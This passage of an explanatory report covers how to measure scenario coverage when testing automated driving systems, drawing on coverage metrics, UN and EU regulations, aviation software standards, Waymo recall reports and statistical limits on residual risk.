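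In the main experiment, two driving programs, UniAD and VAD, drove in DriveArena, a simulator whose images came from a world model. The team made 360 requests using six prompts and two drive lengths. It obtained all the requested evidence for 304 of them (84%) and partial evidence for the other 56. On a separate set of routes, 74 of 80 requests (93%) gave full evidence. Measuring coverage by counting prompts would have credited all 440 requests, including the 62 without full evidence.

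Cui and colleagues also propose that testers may stop testing when recent runs add almost no coverage, reveal almost no new kinds of failure and leave little uncertainty about the failure rate. The share of faulty runs must also be low, and no required condition may be missing. The testers choose all the thresholds. But coverage can also stop growing because the world model keeps generating the same kind of traffic, and the check for missing conditions helps only with conditions that the testers thought to list.

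### Does a database cover the driving it came from?

Many teams derive their tests from a database of recorded scenarios, so scenarios missing from the database are also missing from the tests. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) distinguish between whether such a database covers the operational design domain and whether it covers everything relevant in the recordings.

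For the operational design domain, engineers describe its important aspects with tags, such as "rain" or "lorry", and sort scenarios into categories, such as "cut-in". N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that have tag L. If there are l tags and c categories, tag-based coverage is

(1 / (n·l·c)) · Σ min(n, N(L, C)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a tag and a category. The engineer chooses n, the number of examples required for each pair. With n = 1, one example is enough. With n = 10, a pair with four examples counts as 40% covered.

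For the recordings, M(t) is the number of scenarios in progress at moment t, and T is the set of all recorded moments. Time-based coverage is

(1 / (n·|T|)) · Σ min(n, M(t)),

where the sum runs over all moments in T. With n = 1, this is the share of the recording that belongs to at least one scenario.

Two other measures concern the surrounding road users. Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users that appear in at least one scenario. Actor-over-time coverage also depends on when they appear. For example, a car might count as relevant while it is within 30 metres. If it stays that close for 20 seconds and is part of a scenario for five of those seconds, its actor-based coverage is 100% but its actor-over-time coverage is only 25%.

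de Gelder and colleagues applied the 2024 measures to HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways with more than 40,000 kilometres of driving. They found over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and used 18 tags. Every one of the 180 pairs had at least ten examples, so tag-based coverage was 100% with n = 10. However, all 18 tags describe the type, position, speed or movement of vehicles. None describes weather, light or the road, so this result does not show that the database covers a domain that includes rain or darkness.

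Time-based coverage was about 75%. In the remaining quarter of the recordings, either no vehicle did anything that matched the ten categories or there was no other vehicle. The team notes that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100% without any additional driving.

### Two measures, one recording

A hypothetical recording of a car driving for 200 seconds shows how far these measures can differ. The database has two categories, "following" and "cut-in", and four tags: day, night, dry road and wet road.

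| Seconds | Category | Light | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | Following | Day | Dry |
| 81–90 | Cut-in | Day | Dry |
| 91–190 | Following | Day | Wet |
| 191–200 | None (no car ahead) | Day | Wet |

Scenarios cover 190 of the 200 seconds, so time-based coverage is 95%. Five of the eight tag-category pairs occur: "following" with day, dry and wet, and "cut-in" with day and dry. With n = 1, tag-based coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%.

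The team then drives for another 200 seconds at night on a wet road. The road ahead is empty except during one ten-second cut-in. The cut-in adds two pairs, cut-in at night and cut-in on a wet road, so tag-based coverage rises to 7/8. But only 200 of the 400 seconds now belong to a scenario, so time-based coverage falls to 50%.

| Database | Time-based coverage | Tag-based coverage |
|---|---|---|
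| First 200 seconds | 95% | 62.5% |
| All 400 seconds | 50% | 87.5% |
| All 400 seconds, with the new category "no car ahead" | 100% | 83.3% |

The new category in the bottom row covers all the previously uncovered time. It also adds four pairs, but only three of them occur because the road was never dry when no car was ahead, so tag-based coverage falls slightly.

The car never drove on a dry road at night, and neither measure would show this directly. Tag-based coverage counts each tag separately, so it could reach 100% without any scenario that combines "night" and "dry".

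### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Larger test sets usually have higher coverage and find more faults. Suppose 100 tests cover 20% of scenario classes and reveal three faults, while 1,000 tests cover 60% and reveal eight. The extra faults may be due to the higher coverage, or the tester might have found them by running 900 more tests of the original classes. To separate the effect of coverage from that of size, a study has to compare test sets of equal size.

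Epifanovskaya and colleagues compared covering arrays with random sets of equal size on the small module based on TCAS. The arrays found at most one more of the planted errors than the random sets, and in one case found three fewer.

One reason may be that random sets already cover many combinations. The two inputs with the most values had ten each, which gives 100 pairs. A random set of 100 tests has a 63% chance of containing any given pair, while the array contains all 100. The experiment controls for size, but it concerns small coding errors in one module, not failures in traffic.

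Franco-Vivo's simulation is closer to real driving, but it cannot answer the question because it ignored whether the car passed or failed. De Gelder's 2024 study measured a database and tested no vehicle. To study this directly, researchers could build many sets of 500 scenarios that differ in coverage, run the same driving software on every set, and count the distinct failures that a good driver could have avoided.

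Tests can also achieve high coverage yet miss a fault inside an item that counts as covered. Apollo's merging accidents, for example, all occurred with the approaching car 90 metres away. If a measure treats 80 to 100 metres as one interval, a safe test at 85 metres covers the interval without revealing those accidents.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) report. The regulation was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to the member countries of a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules. It becomes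 law unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it could take effect is the end of January 2027.

The draft covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on international vehicle rules. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They would also need a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

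Coverage is part of the evidence for the safety case. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on how to judge it, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises. Assessors can consider four things and how they depend on one another:

- the environment in which the vehicle operates
- the driving skills it needs, such as merging
- the types of scenario
- compliance with the rules of the road

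According to a footnote, none of these is enough by itself. For example, a shuttle might have driven on every type of road in its domain without having to give way to an ambulance. The summary lists what assessors can examine but gives no percentage a manufacturer must reach.

Under other proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors would choose their own confirmatory tests according to the vehicle's design and the claims in its safety case. They could vary the starting conditions or parameter ranges to check whether the manufacturer's results are representative, and test at the edge of the operational design domain or outside it. They could run the confirmatory tests in simulation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party on automated vehicles received a revised draft of the guidance in September 2026.

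### EU rules and ISO 34502

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding European Union rules for driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two points or park themselves in a car park. The current amended version dates from 24 March 2026.

The 2022 text distinguishes three kinds of scenario. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, non-critical situations. Critical scenarios include rare events and difficult conditions, such as low sun that dazzles a camera. Failure scenarios involve a fault in the vehicle or its driving system.

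*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), which is official but non-binding guidance, explains that the regulation contains a minimum list of scenarios and that the manufacturer must add others for its own operational design domain. The additional scenarios must cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations", and the manufacturer must document how it generated them. The guidance suggests describing a domain in layers and combining their elements to achieve "sufficient coverage", but it leaves the choice of method to the manufacturer.

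The French transport directorate DGITM (2025) notes that a finite list of scenarios in such rules may conflict with the aim of covering as many possibilities as possible, so it recommends listing broad, abstract scenarios. But a single entry such as "another vehicle enters the lane" represents many different gaps and speeds, so a manufacturer could mark it as tested after one easy test.

A footnote in the regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, as a possible limit when a vehicle enters the market. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this is only an example. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk compared with similar services that use human drivers. An authority cannot convert the limit on deaths into a required percentage of scenario classes without knowing how often each class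 occurs and how dangerous it is.

ISO 34502 is an international standard for using scenarios to evaluate the safety of automated driving. According to the 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues, the standard organises risks by the parts of the driving task, such as perception, planning and control. A tester might look for conditions that hide a pedestrian from the sensors when examining perception, and for difficult movements by other cars when examining planning.

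Rules for automated driving also refer to "reasonably foreseeable" collisions, so applying them requires deciding which parameter values are foreseeable. Nakamura and colleagues (2022), whom the review cites, fit a statistical distribution to each parameter and calculate a range that contains 99% of it. This range determines which values are worth testing, but not how many of them the tests must cover. With ten independent parameters, all ten fall within their 99% ranges in only about 90% of scenarios (0.99¹⁰), so the choice of limit matters more as scenarios include more parameters.

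### The SUNRISE framework

The European research project SUNRISE developed a procedure for manufacturers and authorities to organise this evidence. It builds on a UN method that combines simulation, track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring after a vehicle enters service. Engineers create or select scenarios, assign each to a suitable test environment, run the tests, evaluate the results and decide whether the vehicle is safe enough.

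de Gelder and colleagues' 2025 review lists six properties that engineers can measure along the way. Besides coverage, these are completeness (whether a description contains everything needed), criticality (how dangerous a scenario is), diversity (how much scenarios differ), exposure (how often they occur) and complexity (how difficult they are). Coverage and exposure can point to different priorities. A common cut-in and a rare one each count as one scenario class, but the common one may matter far more for the number of accidents.

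In *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to a truck with a trailer, about 16.5 metres long, that reverses to a loading dock by itself. They tested it in the CARLA simulator, with a scale model and with a real truck. Two safety goals guided the tests: the truck must not collide, and it must not operate unless the required conditions are met.

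Users of SUNRISE set the required coverage and the criteria for ending the tests themselves. Skoglund and colleagues say that testing need not be exhaustive if the engineers can argue that no significant gap remains that could create an unreasonable risk. They acknowledge that it is still difficult to judge whether a set of tests covers enough. The argument is easier to make for a fenced loading yard with slow traffic than for a city centre, because fewer kinds of road user and manoeuvre are possible in the yard.

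### Rules for aircraft software

Aviation's precise coverage criteria apply to requirements and code, not to traffic situations. DO-178C is the main guidance for software on aircraft. Sun, Brain and colleagues describe its two steps in *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*. Engineers first write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and check that the tests cover every requirement. They then measure which parts of the code these tests run. If some code never runs, a requirement may be missing, or the program may do something that nobody specified.

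For the most critical software, DO-178C calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Each condition in a decision must be both true and false, and the tests must show that changing it can change the result. Suppose a program raises an alert if two aircraft are converging (A) and they are either less than five miles apart (B) or less than a minute from a loss of separation (C). Four tests are enough, although there are eight combinations:

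| Test | A | B | C | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. Full coverage therefore means covering every item on a known, finite list. But if a programmer wrote four miles instead of five, tests at two and ten miles would satisfy MC/DC without revealing the error.

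Sun and colleagues add tests at such limits. For the requirement "M is at least 0 and N is at most 1,000", plain MC/DC gives three cases, while their method gives eight, including M exactly 0 and N exactly 1,000. A model checker then finds inputs for each case.

Sun and colleagues tried the method on two components from Rolls-Royce. In ten of the eleven subprograms, the generated tests ran every statement. In the other, they ran only 68.75%, and the engineers had to refine the formal requirements. The team hopes to replace much of the manual work, which they estimate takes two days per function. At 25 lines per function, 250,000 lines of code would take 20,000 days. They equate this with 50 person-years, but at 220 working days a year it would be about 90.

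DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with proof in low-level verification. It also supplements DO-278A, the equivalent guidance for air traffic software on the ground, where AutoResolver and TSAFE would run. Developers can count a proof as verification only if the proof tool has been approved or the verification process itself produces the necessary evidence. Sun and colleagues wrote that few companies were considering this option because they expected formal methods to be expensive.

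None of these criteria requires tests to cover a set share of encounter geometries. If two encounters at different angles run the same code in AutoResolver, one test can satisfy the structural requirement for both.

Structural coverage is even less informative for neural networks. The program for a network mainly multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, so a single test can run almost every statement. What the network has learned is in its weights, not in its code. Pei and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate, and Tian and colleagues (2018) applied it to driving networks. But tests could activate every neuron in one of the ACAS Xu networks and still reach only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons.

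Aviation bodies have therefore worked on separate guidance for machine learning. The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint effort in 2019 to write a standard. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed that developers define an operational design domain for each machine-learning component and show that the training and test data represent it.

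## How much risk can remain after full coverage?

If a manufacturer tests at least one concrete scenario from every class in its catalogue, scenario-class coverage is 100%. Even if the car passes every test, it may fail in other scenarios of the same classes, in situations the catalogue leaves out, or on real roads that differ from the simulated ones.

### Untested scenarios in a tested class

As in falsification, random tests that all pass put an upper limit on the failure rate, which here is the share p of scenarios in a class that make the car fail. After n independent passes, the 95% confidence limit is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

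| Passed tests in the class | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

A single pass therefore rules out only the possibility that almost every scenario in the class fails. The full feature tree that Schallau and colleagues used on simulated traffic has 5,040 classes. Lowering the limit to 1% in every class would take 299 passes per class, or about 1.5 million tests. Even then, if 1% of the scenarios in every class caused a failure, about 250 classes would pass all their tests by luck. Testing only the hardest case in each class would take far fewer tests, but five of the eight autopilots that Li, Sifakis and colleagues examined failed some tests that were easier than ones they had passed.

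A car can also pass a test without having to react to anything, which Li and colleagues call false acceptance. In their example, a car merges onto a main road at the same constant speed as an approaching car. The two can collide only if both are within five metres of the merging point at the same time, so their starting distances from that point must differ by no more than ten metres. If testers draw both distances at random between 0 and 200 metres, a car that ignores all other traffic passes about 90% of the tests and has a 36% chance of passing ten in a row. Li and colleagues therefore count a test as relevant only if the car has to change its speed to pass.

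The 3/n limit holds only for independent tests. Suppose testers take 100 recorded cut-ins and make ten versions of each by changing the colour of the other car. If the ten versions always pass or fail together, the 1,000 runs count as only 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.3%. A simulator with unrealistically good brakes is a worse problem, because every run may pass only because of the brakes. The limit also applies to only one version of the software, so testers cannot simply add up passes from before and after an update.

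### Situations the catalogue leaves out

Recorded drives can show roughly how much a catalogue is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation belongs to a class nobody has seen yet:

N₁/N

Here N is the number of observations, and N₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once. The formula works because, if we remove one observation at random, its class is new to the remaining data only if no other observation belongs to it. This is true of N₁ of the N observations.

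For example, suppose an engineer sorts 1,000 recorded driving segments into classes. Twenty common classes hold 900 segments, another 25 classes hold 70 segments with at least two each, and 30 classes have one segment each. The estimated share of driving that belongs to unseen classes is 30/1,000, or 3%, so about six of the next 200 segments should come from such classes. Tests that cover all 75 known classes would therefore still miss about 3% of the driving.

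This estimate also requires independent observations. Schallau and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with one kind of weather and one time of day, which produced more than 1,100 segments per run on average. If it rained at night in only one run, that combination would appear in over 1,000 segments, so it would add nothing to N₁. Counting runs instead would give one combination seen once in 100 observations, which suggests a 1% chance that the next run has a new combination.

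Engineers also look for saturation, the point at which more driving adds hardly any new classes. Hartjen, Philipp and colleagues, in *Classification of Driving Maneuvers in Urban Traffic for Parametrization of Test Scenarios*, describe city traffic as a series of manoeuvres that a program can detect in recorded test drives. In related work, they found no clear saturation for sequences of manoeuvres. Longer sequences take more data to saturate because more of them are possible. Ten manoeuvres can form 1,000 sequences of three and 100,000 of five. De Gelder and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many sequences exist in real traffic, so engineers cannot calculate what percentage they have seen.

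Neither method can reveal a feature that nobody listed. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The 5,040-class tree has no feature for flooded roads, so a program would put such a drive in an ordinary class for rain and light traffic. If that class already had several segments, N₁ would not change, so the Good–Turing estimate would give no warning. Someone has to notice the flood, add it to the tree and sort the old recordings again.

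### The school-bus recall

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. American drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars stopped or slowed for the bus, but some set off again too early.

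The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The feature caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

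Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known case occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knows of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

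A scenario catalogue for American streets would almost certainly include a stopped school bus. But if the test ended once the car had stopped, a car that would have moved off too early would still pass. The test has to check that the car stays stopped until the bus switches off its lights and retracts its stop arm.

The test would also have to recreate the circumstances in which the software classified the vehicle as blocking someone. If that happened in 1% of encounters with school buses, 50 random tests would have about a 61% chance of missing the fault (0.99⁵⁰). Passes from before the August release would be no evidence on this point, because the older software did not behave this way. A manufacturer with full coverage in July could therefore have had a new fault by September in a class it had already covered, even though the catalogue had not changed.

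### Perception errors and other drivers

Roadworks are an even more obvious scenario to include in a catalogue. Yet in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned motorway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted motorway driving, updated the software of all its driverless vehicles by 29 June and issued a recall.

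The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a motorway near Burlingame, California (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Six days later, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from motorways, and Waymo paused driverless motorway rides in all its markets. The company said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

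A simulation that gives the planner the true position of every cone cannot expose a failure to recognise roadworks. Let E stand for a perception error. Then

P(failure) ≤ P(E) + P(failure, given no E).

If a planner passes tests in 10,000 independent simulated construction zones, the second term is at most 0.03%. If perception misses one real construction zone in 200, the first term is 0.5%, and the limit for the whole car is 0.53%. Passing a million more planner tests would lower that limit only to about 0.50%.

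The reactions of other drivers are also hard to simulate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. If the scripted driver behind the tested car always brakes in time, a simulation will miss crashes in which the tested car is rear-ended.

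### How many miles would be enough?

Real driving includes unlisted situations, perception errors and other people's reactions, so it can address all these gaps at once. The difficulty is the number of miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, started from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a test that can pass or fail. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a death, the confidence C after n miles without a death is

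C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln R.

With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. This is the 3/n rule again, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

All this would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a statistical test would need 11.3 billion miles to show that the cars are better, assuming their true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the automated cars about 99. The second number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 99), so the difference of 25 is about 2.5 standard deviations. That is just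 enough for 95% confidence with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% better, the test would take 215 billion miles.

Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so they need far less driving:

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
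| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million in the table and about 2.4% of the 11 billion. The total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June, and at that pace Waymo would need about 55 more years to reach 11 billion. The comparison is rough because the national death rate includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo drives mostly in cities. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, saying it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

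Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The figures through March imply about three of these serious crashes, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers.

The insurance institute's study supports the finding with a different method. Companies must report even minor contact involving a driverless car, while many human drivers never report small crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. On this basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million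 miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The result depends on the researchers' judgement of each case, and they consider the method unsustainable as incidents increase.

These totals combine many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. A release that stays in service for two months would cover about 33 million miles at Waymo's 2026 pace. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that the release's death rate is below about 9 per 100 million miles, which is eight times the human rate. Waymo responds that the crash figures measure the overall effect of its service, and that it decides whether a new release is ready by other means, including a safety case.

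Crash rates can also miss bad driving that has not yet hurt anyone. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one safety specialist argues that negligent driving and shifting risk from one group to another matter for public acceptance, regardless of the average crash rate. The school-bus fault led to 12 citations and no crashes, so it did not change the injury statistics.

### Testing rare situations on purpose

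Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended supplementing road tests with simulation, accelerated testing and scenario testing. Advocates of scenario testing argue that most miles are uneventful and reveal almost nothing, so testers should simulate the dangerous situations and then correct for how rare they are. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of all scenarios and the car fails in a share pᵢ of that class, the overall failure rate is

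Σ wᵢpᵢ.

Suppose one cut-in in 100,000 leaves a gap of less than five metres, and the car crashes in 10% of these tight cut-ins but in no others. The overall crash rate is then one in a million cut-ins. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 crashes, which would take 96 million random simulations. At ten seconds each, these would take 30 years. A tester who simulates only tight cut-ins needs about 860 runs, which take less than two and a half hours, and then divides the observed crash rate by 100,000.

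Importance sampling is the general form of this method. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic. Testers draw scenarios from another distribution, g(x), that makes dangerous ones more common, and weight each failure by f(x)/g(x). The average of these weights over all runs, counting each pass as zero, estimates the failure rate in real traffic.

The saving depends on knowing f, the exposure model. If tight cut-ins are three times as common as the tester believes, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. Engineers would need about 9.6 million recorded cut-ins to measure a frequency of one in 100,000 to within 20%. The HighD motorway recordings contain just over 200,000 scenarios across all ten of de Gelder's categories.

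So the method still requires a great deal of driving, but any car with suitable sensors can make the recordings, including one with a human driver. The recordings remain useful after a software update, whereas miles driven by the old software lose much of their value. But the recordings become less reliable if people behave differently around driverless cars, for example by cutting in more closely because they expect the car to brake.

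Testing mainly dangerous scenarios can also miss failures in ordinary ones. Suppose the car also crashes in one ordinary cut-in in a million because of a rare perception error. The true crash rate doubles, but a tester who simulates only tight cut-ins will never see the additional crashes. To bound the failure rate in ordinary cut-ins at one in a million, the tester would need three million passes, in simulations realistic enough to reproduce the error.

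The weights must also account for driving that no class describes. In the Good–Turing example, 3% of segments belong to classes nobody has seen yet. Even if the car never failed in any known class, the tests alone could not show that its overall failure rate was below 3% of segments. A car that recognised unfamiliar situations and stopped safely would fail much less often, but the manufacturer would need separate evidence that its car can do this.
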